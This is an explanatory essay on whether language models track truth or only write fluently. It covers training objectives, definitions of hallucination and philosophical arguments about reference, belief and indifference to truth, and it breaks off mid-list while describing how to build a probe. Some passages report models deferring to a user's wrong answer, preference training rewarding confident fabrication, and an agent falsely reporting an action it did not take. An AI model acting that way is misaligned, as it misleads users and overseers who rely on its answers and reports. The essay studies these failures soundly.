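# Whether language models get content right or only write fluently, and how to train and test them for it

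## How language models are trained, and what getting content right means

A language model is a computer program that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It can write whole pages by repeatedly picking a likely word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large models of this kind. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents and draft stories. Their prose is nearly always fluent, but fluent prose can still get its content wrong. Researchers agree on how the models are trained, but some doubt that a program trained to predict words can be guided by facts about the world at all, while others think that predicting words well enough requires considerable knowledge of the world.

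### Next-token prediction

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the training software gives the model a stretch of existing text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software checks the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text. *RLP* (2025), a paper on pretraining methods, traces this idea to Claude Shannon in 1951 and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2003. It remains the usual first stage of training.

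The penalty for a poor prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and xₜ is the token at position t. A token that received probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one that received 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that received 0.01 adds 4.6. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the quantity as a measure of surprise. After each batch of text, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the sum for the same text would be slightly lower. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the actual token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains. Other continuations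 become less likely only in this way, and no one marks any sentence as false.

The product of this stage is a base model. Suppose now, with invented figures, that the training texts contain many sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is", and that 60% of them go on with "Canberra", which is correct, and 40% with "Sydney". Let the model give probability q to Canberra and 1 − q to Sydney. Its average loss on these sentences is

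−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

With q = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or 0.67 nats. If the model gave Canberra 0.95 instead, the average would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00, or 1.23 nats, because the penalty would fall slightly on each true sentence but rise sharply on each false one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average penalty is lowest at exactly q = 0.6. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. It encourages calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a statement turns out right. But here the model's confidence matches the share of sentences that name Canberra, which is a poor estimate of whether Canberra is the capital. If 60% of the sentences named Sydney instead, the best prediction would be 0.6 for Sydney.

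In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a controlled version of this example by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, models of up to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability. Simply copying the frequencies would give 50%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When only 40% of the solutions were correct, the models preferred the false version in 72% of pairs. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. The Sydney mistake is a consistent error, since people who get the capital wrong tend to give the same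 wrong answer. The evidence is thin, because this is a single-author preprint on models of at most about 3 billion parameters, and one consistent false rule of a different design did lose probability to the correct solutions, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain.

### What the surrounding text adds

Some kinds of text are more accurate than others, which the Canberra calculation ignores. Suppose that half of the sentences come from atlases and encyclopedias, where 98% name Canberra, and half from casual posts, where 22% do. The overall share is still 60%, and a model that ignores the difference still has a loss of 0.67 nats. A model that uses context to tell the two kinds of text apart, and gives Canberra a probability of 0.98 or 0.22 accordingly, has an average loss of about 0.31. A model can therefore lower its loss by working out what sort of writer produced the text. Predicting careful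 writers well then depends on getting the facts right, because such writers keep producing sentences that appear in no earlier text, and the common feature of those sentences is that they fit the facts.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the mechanism in a toy case. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author: some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He then trained a small network on the articles without labeling the authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five tokens. When he started the network in the state typical of one type, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs. The network could reproduce the beliefs of any one type of author, even though the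 network as a whole had no consistent view of the toy world.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined how models recognise a careful writer. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biographies of invented people, with conflicting details in different styles. Afterwards the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novelistic version in about 64% of comparisons, and it favoured good spelling over bad in about 60%. The researchers then attached made-up newspaper names to the biographies and made those under one group of names agree with more of the remaining data. The model came to favour that group. This suggests that the model picks up on agreement with the bulk of its other texts, which is a fair proxy for truth on most subjects but fails wherever the majority is wrong.

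The strongest case for a general "truthful writer" inside a model comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on correct answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. On held-out questions about unrelated topics, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the automatic judge's figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help on the test, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training changed which kind of writer the model imitates. They also concede that "no" is often the right answer in this test, and a model could learn to answer "no" without learning anything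 about truth.

### Post-training

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Given a quiz question, it may produce another one, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually come in lists. The example is from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, the name for all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually has three steps:

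- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of instructions with good responses;
- preference training, in which people, or a model of them, choose the better of two answers and training makes such answers more likely;
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests.

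In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training increases a number called the reward. The reward typically covers the whole answer (*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, 2025), whereas next-token prediction scores every token. Of the three steps, only the last scores correctness directly, and only for tasks that a program can mark. Preference training rewards whatever the raters like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

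*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on selected material rich in mathematics, code and question answering (two runs of 100 billion tokens each), and then on 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. These stages took about 47 days. Fine-tuning and training on preferences and checked rewards took about nine more. The stages overlap in content, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the middle stage, before post-training began.

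A common view is that post-training adds little knowledge to a model and mainly changes how it responds. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found broad support for this view, though post-training did not always help the models use what they already represented. Given statements with and without a "not" in them, a classifier reading the models' internal activations could separate true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered as if that information were missing. Post-training corrected their answers. On a different task, telling human-written from machine-written German texts, it made the answers worse on average.

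### Right by which standard?

Language models typically fail by presenting a plausible statement as fact when it is false or has no support, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical theory of why training produces such errors. It also gives an example in which three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

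*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover false statements in general. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) now separate factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with a source or an instruction. Fiction adds a third standard, and the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is judged differently under each of the three.

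The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false when judged by the facts of the world. But if a user asks for a summary of a pupil's essay that makes this claim, the standard is the essay, and an accurate summary reports that it names Sydney. A summary that changes Sydney to Canberra without saying so misreports the essay, even though Canberra is the capital. In a novel about an alternative Australia governed from Sydney, the claim is correct, and the error would be a later chapter that sends the prime minister home to an official residence in Canberra without explanation. Fiction also has to affect its reader. A story can keep every date and eye colour consistent and still fail to move people, and there is no record to check that against.

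Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who tests for hallucination should state three things in advance: the reference world that defines what is true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For example, suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation would call that a hallucination, but a researcher on general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues' own definition is narrower than the usual one because it counts only claims that are false in the reference world. If a model invents a population for Freedonia, the made-up country in the film *Duck Soup*, they class the figure as "unknown", whereas the usual definition would count it as a hallucination because nothing supports it. They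 acknowledge that no complete reference world exists for open questions, so in practice testers measure agreement with a dated snapshot of an encyclopedia or database.

### Signs that a system pursues accuracy

A model can be right because it memorised the answer or because it repeats a popular belief that happens to be true. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the model selects its answers for accuracy. Four patterns of behaviour are better evidence, and an outsider can observe all of them.

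One mark of getting content right is that a model changes its answer when the facts change, but not when only the plausibility changes. Many existing tests cannot measure this. NQ-Swap, one of the sets used in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), places a passage with a substituted answer before a question and records whether the model follows the passage. A model that believed everything it read would follow it every time. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a better design, which asks the same question with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide. It also varies the persuasiveness of the wording separately from the quality of the source, and credits the model for changing its answer only when the evidence warrants it. Current models would not do uniformly well on such a test.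 *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports the encouraging result that 13 models ranked types of source by credibility very consistently, but also that repeating a claim from a weak source could overturn the ranking, though repetition adds no evidence. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Qwen model adopted misleading answers about equally often whether the prompt described their source as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable.

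Getting content right also includes abstention, which means that the system declines to answer, or says that it does not know, when it lacks the knowledge. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error, so a test of abstention has to check whether the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

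A system that pursues accuracy also spends effort on checking, especially when checking is easy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, although the instruction to give only a number left no room to spell it out. Liu and colleagues describe a software agent that claims to click a "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Checking the page would have prevented the error. A long display of reasoning is weak evidence of checking. Stronger evidence is that the system sometimes changes its first answer after checking it, and that it checks doubtful claims more than safe ones.

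The hardest behavior to produce by preference training is self-correction that loses the user's approval. Human raters prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of causes, so a model trained on their choices has an incentive to agree. In one case in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Qwen3-32B solved a numerical problem correctly, then switched to a student's wrong answer when the prompt mentioned it. The paper does not claim to identify the cause. A direct test would let the model make a mistake that pleases the user, show it the evidence against the mistake, and check whether it admits the mistake. Giving in to every objection is also a way to seek approval, so the test also needs cases in which the user objects to a correct answer.

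## The arguments over whether a text predictor can mean what it says or care whether it is true

The tests just described treat a model's sentences as claims that can be right or wrong. Some linguists and philosophers object that a program trained to predict text makes no claims, or makes them with no regard for truth. They raise three separate questions: whether a model's words refer to things in the world, whether the model has anything like beliefs, and whether it is indifferent to truth. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a student who pads an essay with "Napoleon was born in Sicily" refers to Napoleon even without having a belief about his birthplace or caring whether the sentence is true. Similarly, a thermometer's readings depend on the temperature even though it has no beliefs.

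### Do the words refer to anything?

The best-known argument that a text predictor cannot mean what it says concerns what a model can learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. If a model is trained only to predict strings, its training data contains many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

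Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2,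 a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller also give two less dramatic cases. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does, and then has to execute a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair. They argue that the training data lack what the tasks need, and that more data of the same kind would not supply it. They add that children do not learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German from it, and toddlers learn the names of things that they and an adult are both paying attention to.

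In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this picture of language models its popular name, "stochastic parrots". Rehak (2025) explains the image in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* as a parrot that reproduces word sequences according to statistical rules.

The octopus argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings, so it covers base models but leaves open what a post-trained assistant can learn. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension data, because such data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. Code on GitHub also includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, provided that its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Reinforcement learning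 with verifiable rewards does something similar when the task is code, although passing a code test does not connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that words can refer without any such learning. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the pattern means nothing. But when Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend, he says something about Peano, though it is false because Gödel proved it. Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, and that sentence was false, so his beliefs fit Gödel better than Peano. His word still refers to Peano because he took the name from people who took it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that something outside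 the speaker's head fixes reference.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example makes the same point about "water". Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but each group's word refers to the liquid on its own planet. Putnam also observed that speakers defer to experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

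A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read has input with the same history as his. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the octopus-style objection overlooks this because it treats the training text as bare shapes. In their view, whether the model's use of the name refers depends on whether the model belongs to the community that passes the name along. They think its ordinary use of language is evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also allow that a model may belong to many communities at once, which would leave some of its references indeterminate.

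Externalists disagree about which systems can refer and why. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Butlin (2021) grants reference to chatbots but not to plain language models, while Cappelen and Dever (2021) grant it to models but think the standard theories are too centred on human beings to explain why. Mandelkern and Linzen count the view of Mollo and Millière (2023) among those closest to their own. Mollo and Millière call the issue the vector grounding problem, because a model computes with vectors (lists of numbers) and something has to connect those numbers with things in the world.

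Mandelkern and Linzen point out in a note that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the link between form and meaning, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words have that link. Both sides could be right. An externalist could say that the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, because the octopus took the word from two people who used it for coconuts, even though the octopus still could not help anyone build a catapult.

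A harder objection for externalists is that perhaps nobody can use "Peano" to refer to Peano without intending to. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a strong form of this requirement, on which speakers refer to whoever fits their beliefs. Luke means to speak of the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he ends up speaking of Peano, who did not prove it. The example does not rule out a weaker requirement, because Luke may still intend to use the name for whomever other people use it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so externalism does not by itself remove the need for an intention. That seems correct, and the dispute then becomes whether a model has intentions of the required kind.

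Whether a model's words refer matters less for judging its accuracy than the intensity of the debate suggests. Luke refers to Peano and is wrong about him, so reference is no sign of accuracy. The same test also catches a model's error whether or not its words refer. If they do, a model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has made a false statement. If they don't, readers will still take the sentence as a statement about Australia and be misinformed.

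### Does the model have beliefs?

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argues for caution with words such as "knows" and "believes". He separates the bare model, which computes likely continuations of a text, from the larger system around it, such as a chatbot. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob answers "Burundi", and a simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob understands that a person has asked him something and wants to know the answer, and he could look at a map, ask somebody or think again. The bare model has only computed which words are likely to come next, which is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan accepts that a model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks that an encyclopedia literally believes what is printed in it.

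Shanahan holds that anything with beliefs must be able to update them appropriately in the light of evidence from the world, so how well talk of belief fits depends on the system. He finds such talk a little less misleading for a chatbot that consults outside sources and changes its answers accordingly. He thinks it would perhaps be less problematic still for an imagined system that makes guesses about an image, checks them against the image and then trains itself not to repeat the false ones. In his view, preference training alone changes little, because the model then predicts which words people would be likely to write and raters would approve of.

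Shanahan's advice about language is sound, because someone who hears that a chatbot "knows" where Burundi is may expect it to have a person's other abilities too. Shanahan also makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. That does not follow from the training objective, which determines which outputs lower the loss but not what computation produces them. Shanahan allows that training might discover mechanisms that nobody designed. Experiments on models' internal activations could test whether any of these mechanisms track truth, and Laubrock's results are a reason to run them.

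Shanahan's condition for belief has the advantage that an outsider can test it, and some current models would do badly. The Qwen model whose answers hardly depended on a source's stated reliability was not weighing evidence as he requires.

### Is the model indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a precise meaning in his essay *On Bullshit*. A lie misrepresents the facts or what the speaker believes about them. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about either, but does misrepresent what he is up to. For example, a candidate who says whatever will please voters seems to be trying to inform them but isn't, though what the candidate says may be true.

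In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They distinguish soft bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, where the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they reflect what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce convincing, human-like text. Its output is more accurate than chance because true sentences are often likely ones, but a good human bullshitter is also more accurate than chance. They are less sure about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a speaker with beliefs and aims, and they think this amounts to deceiving the audience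 if a function can count as an intention.

They also want to replace the word "hallucination", because a person who hallucinates has temporarily failed to perceive the world as they normally do, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. They argue that the word encourages people to try the wrong fix, which is connecting the model to better sources. Their evidence is that in 2023 ChatGPT still made mistakes on multi-step problems even with access to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. That finding was about particular early systems and gives no general reason why access to sources must fail.

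The argument that language models are indifferent to truth because they have no intentions is the weaker of the two. A thermometer has no intentions either, so by the same reasoning it is indifferent to the temperature, yet it is a good guide to it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate a similar objection about rocks, and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. This explains why its errors are dangerous, but does not show that a lack of intentions makes it inaccurate. The argument from design is stronger because it rests on how models are trained. It describes next-token prediction well and preference training even better, since raters often reward confidence, but it does not fit training that rewards only correct answers.

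Published replies challenge the thesis on several grounds. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to something that is not an agent, and says the danger lies in systems that simulate expertise without logical grounding. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* argues that Frankfurt's project was a moral one and that the Glasgow philosophers misunderstand both the philosophy and the technology. Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) treats the matter as practical and asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. These replies weaken the case for the label more than the worry behind it, which is that training may select for sounding right. Other researchers have tried to quantify that worry with a "bullshit index".

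### A proof that language models "are not factual"

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, turns the charge of indifference into mathematics. He makes four assumptions:

- every string x describes exactly one state of the world, R(x), so no sentence is ambiguous;
- a valuation V gives each state the value 1 if it obtains and 0 if it does not, and V₀ is the valuation for the actual world;
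- the model learns a distribution f̂ from a corpus C and, given a prompt P, outputs the most probable string ŷ;
- the model never observes V₀, so f̂(x | C, P, V) = f̂(x | C, P) for every possible V.

Bouyamourn calls a model factual only if every string ŷ that it outputs is true in the actual world, written V₀[R(ŷ)] = 1. He then proves that the most probable string need not be true. His proof considers an output ŷ that is true in one possible world and false in another. The model has no access to whether ŷ is true in either world, so it outputs ŷ in both, and the actual world could be the one where ŷ is false.

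A second theorem extends this to a corpus that contains only true sentences. Suppose the corpus gives the correct birthdays of thousands of people but not Ana Novak's, and the model supplies a date for her anyway. Every sentence in the corpus could be true whether or not that date is right. The ability to write new sentences makes these models useful, but it also lets them write sentences that the corpus doesn't support.

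The proofs are valid, but they establish very little. Bouyamourn himself says they show only that hallucination is always possible, not that it always happens. By his definition, a model that errs once in a billion answers is no more factual than one that errs half the time. The argument also changes the world while keeping the corpus fixed, so the Canberra example requires an Australia governed from Sydney in which every atlas still names Canberra. That is possible, but atlases name Canberra because it is the capital. If the capital were different, the atlases would almost certainly be different too, and so would the model. Bouyamourn comes close to this point in a footnote, where he says that encyclopedia writers have already observed the world for the model and recorded it as text. His proof would also apply to a person who had only read about Australia.

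The fourth assumption fails for a model that developers later reward for checked answers. Suppose that training includes the question about Australia's capital, and that a program gives a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for anything else. If the capital were Sydney, and the program's answer key were accurate, it would reward "Sydney", and training would produce a different model. The proof can then no longer change the fact while leaving the output alone. If D is the set of checked questions, the learned distribution is

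f̂(x | C, P, V₀ on D)

where "V₀ on D" stands for the correct answers to those questions. For a question outside D the proof works as before: choose two worlds that agree on the corpus and on every question in D, and let them differ on Ana Novak's birthday. The conclusion that nothing guarantees truth therefore survives. What does not survive is the stronger reading, on which training never receives any information about truth. Whether rewards on checked questions make a model more accurate on unchecked ones is an empirical matter, and no proof of this kind can decide it.

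Even on the checked questions, the model can give false answers. The program compares answers with a record of the facts, which may be wrong. If the record is wrong, a model that matches it is, in Bouyamourn's terms, faithful to its evidence without being factual. The reward also only makes correct answers more likely, so the model can still give wrong ones.

Bouyamourn's own remedy is a filter. The system collects verified sentences and learns to recognise paraphrases of them. It then prints the model's answer only if the answer paraphrases a verified sentence, and otherwise prints "I don't know." He considers this inefficient and expects that reinforcement learning could do a similar job with a tolerable loss of accuracy, so he does not regard his theorem as a permanent limit on language models. Taken literally, the filter's guarantee would require suppressing the correct answer to a new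 multiplication problem unless someone had already put that answer in the verified set.

### The sceptical view after post-training

In a June 2025 conference paper, Rehak restates the sceptical view for the period since ChatGPT and goes further than the Glasgow philosophers. He argues that a language model can neither lie nor talk careless nonsense, because both would require an internal state and a motivation. He says the model outputs exactly what its architecture and data determine, and the meaning of the words cannot matter to it. Truth and accuracy are therefore, in his view, not relevant criteria for its responses and "cannot easily become so", and the model cannot, strictly speaking, even make mistakes.

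Part of this holds whatever is going on inside the models. Rehak concludes that complaints about false output should go to the companies that deploy the systems, since companies, unlike the models, have interests and can know the truth. He also warns that good style is no evidence of good content, because style is what these models learn best. Reiter (2024), in *In 2019 LM output was fluent but not trustworthy*, had reached a similar conclusion from experience. Reiter, who teaches natural language generation, noticed that he was describing the models of 2024 to his students in the same terms as those of 2019. The newer models made fewer content errors, but people still had to check the text wherever accuracy mattered. He suspected a fundamental limitation, but said he had no data on how much of the improvement came from better technology and how much from engineering effort.

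Rehak's argument from mechanism is less convincing. Code and data also fully determine a chess program's moves, yet those moves still depend on the position on the board. He describes a model's output as a variation on a statistical average text, which fits poorly with Andreas's toy network, whose output followed the beliefs of one type of author at a time. Most importantly, his account of how a chatbot produces text covers only next-word prediction. When training rewards answers that have been checked for correctness, accuracy is a criterion. Rehak's word "easily" is still partly justified, because programs cannot check most of the claims in an ordinary essay.

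### What would count against each argument

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. It would therefore count against their argument if a base model dealt reliably with new emergencies like the bear, or worked out the output of programs it had never seen run. But they also say that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched translations, accurate translation might not require understanding. If they respond to every success this way, no result can refute the argument, so a fair test has to specify in advance which task requires meaning. It also has to use a base model, since the argument does not cover later training.

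Accuracy scores are not evidence for or against the claim that a model's words refer, because people can refer to things they are wrong about. Mandelkern and Linzen would have to concede if there were a good argument that reference requires an intention and that models have none. Their opponents' position would be harder to defend if researchers found states inside a model that function as an intention to use a name as other people use it.

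Shanahan's caution about belief would be much less applicable to a system that changed its answers when the evidence changed but not when only the wording changed. For the bare model, the relevant evidence would be an internal mechanism that responds to whether a claim is true, even when the true claim is not the most frequent one in the training text.

One version of the bullshit argument holds that a model without intentions is indifferent to truth by definition, so nothing the model does could count as evidence against it. The version based on how models are designed can be tested. Developers can show what they rewarded, and testers can ask questions where the true answer is less convincing or less welcome than a false one. If a model usually gave the true answer to such questions, even on topics where its answers were never checked in training, it would be hard to describe as indifferent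 to truth.

The only way to refute a valid theorem is to show that one of its premises does not hold. The looser idea that prediction does not distinguish truth from falsehood can be tested empirically. Krestnikov's small models provide evidence on both sides, since they favoured correct solutions over random errors but not over errors that followed a single false rule. Rehak's claim that accuracy cannot easily become a criterion would fail if training on checkable tasks also reduced errors in claims that no program can check. The most practical test is for Reiter's conclusion, which would no longer hold in a field where accuracy matters if people could stop checking the text and nothing went wrong.

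## Testing whether a model represents the world and tracks truth

Experiments can settle parts of these disputes. A tester can study what a model writes or examine the numbers it computes before writing. Studying the writing is easier to arrange because companies rarely let outsiders see their models' internals.

### Languages that nobody has written

A model can often answer a question well either by continuing familiar word patterns or by using what the question says, and the answer alone does not show which it did. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages to tell the two apart. They explained the rules of each language in English, gave no sample sentences, and asked models to write in it. Correct answers are full of letter pairs and constructions that hardly ever occur in real text, so a model that only continued familiar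 patterns would get them wrong. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 (with and without its "thinking" mode, where it writes out its reasoning first), OLMo 2 and Llama 3, which was the only base model. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule.

One set of tasks checks whether models repeat odd letter pairs merely because the prompt contains them. The first prompt asks for an ordinary English story. The second lists rare letter pairs but still asks for an ordinary story. The third gives the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. For the three models whose stories the researchers separated from any surrounding English, the median share of rare pairs was:

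| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Showing models the rare pairs had a small effect, and telling them to use the pairs had a very large one. But Llama 3 barely responded to the instruction: its median rose from 0 to 0.04%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of seeing the list.

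In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw" beside each main verb. Neighbouring verbs in English usually have related meanings. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated to the main verb, the paired verbs became less similar in every model.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In the first system "-qw" marks the past tense, but in the second "-jx" marks the past and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. All the models' answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were. In a version where the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, Qwen3 in thinking mode had a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it occasionally matched the key exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Memorisation is unlikely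 to explain the results, because the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 telltale strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

These results are hard to explain if models only track which tokens tend to appear together, the view Zimmerman and colleagues set out to refute. They have less bearing on the octopus argument. Turning "-qw" into "-jx" relates one form to another and requires no contact with anything outside language, so a clever octopus could do it. Bender and Koller's argument also concerns base models, and the base model gave the weakest evidence. The preprint has smaller problems too. A copying error made two of the three versions of one story prompt identical, and the prompts that mention the rare pairs differ from those that ask for them in ways other than the request itself.

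### Testing a fact through its neighbours

Shanahan's condition that beliefs must respond to evidence suggests another behavioural test. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they put misleading material in the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt favoured him.

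It is sometimes reasonable for a model to change its answer to match what several other people say, because what they say is evidence. Xu and colleagues therefore also used material that gives no reason to change the answer, such as correct facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton. A model that then switches to Leibniz is responding to the topic of the prompt.

They also tried to predict which answers would hold. For each fact they wrote several questions about related facts, and combined the results in a score:

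S = p* · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figure for each of the m related questions. Suppose a model always names Canberra as Australia's capital. If it answers three related questions correctly 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, the score is 0.87. If the figures are 90%, 80% and 20%, the score is only 0.52, although the main answer is just as consistent. When other speakers put pressure on Qwen3 about facts it had always got right, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. In a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points. Knowing the surrounding facts helps, but both versions still abandoned correct answers fairly often, even on the highest-scoring facts.

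When a model switches to Palis, researchers cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has lost track of the right answer or still represents that answer but writes something else. To find out, they have to examine the model's internals.

### How to build a probe

At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. The usual procedure has five steps.

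1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, with equal numbers of each.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the vector h at one layer, usually at the last token, which can draw on all the earlier ones.
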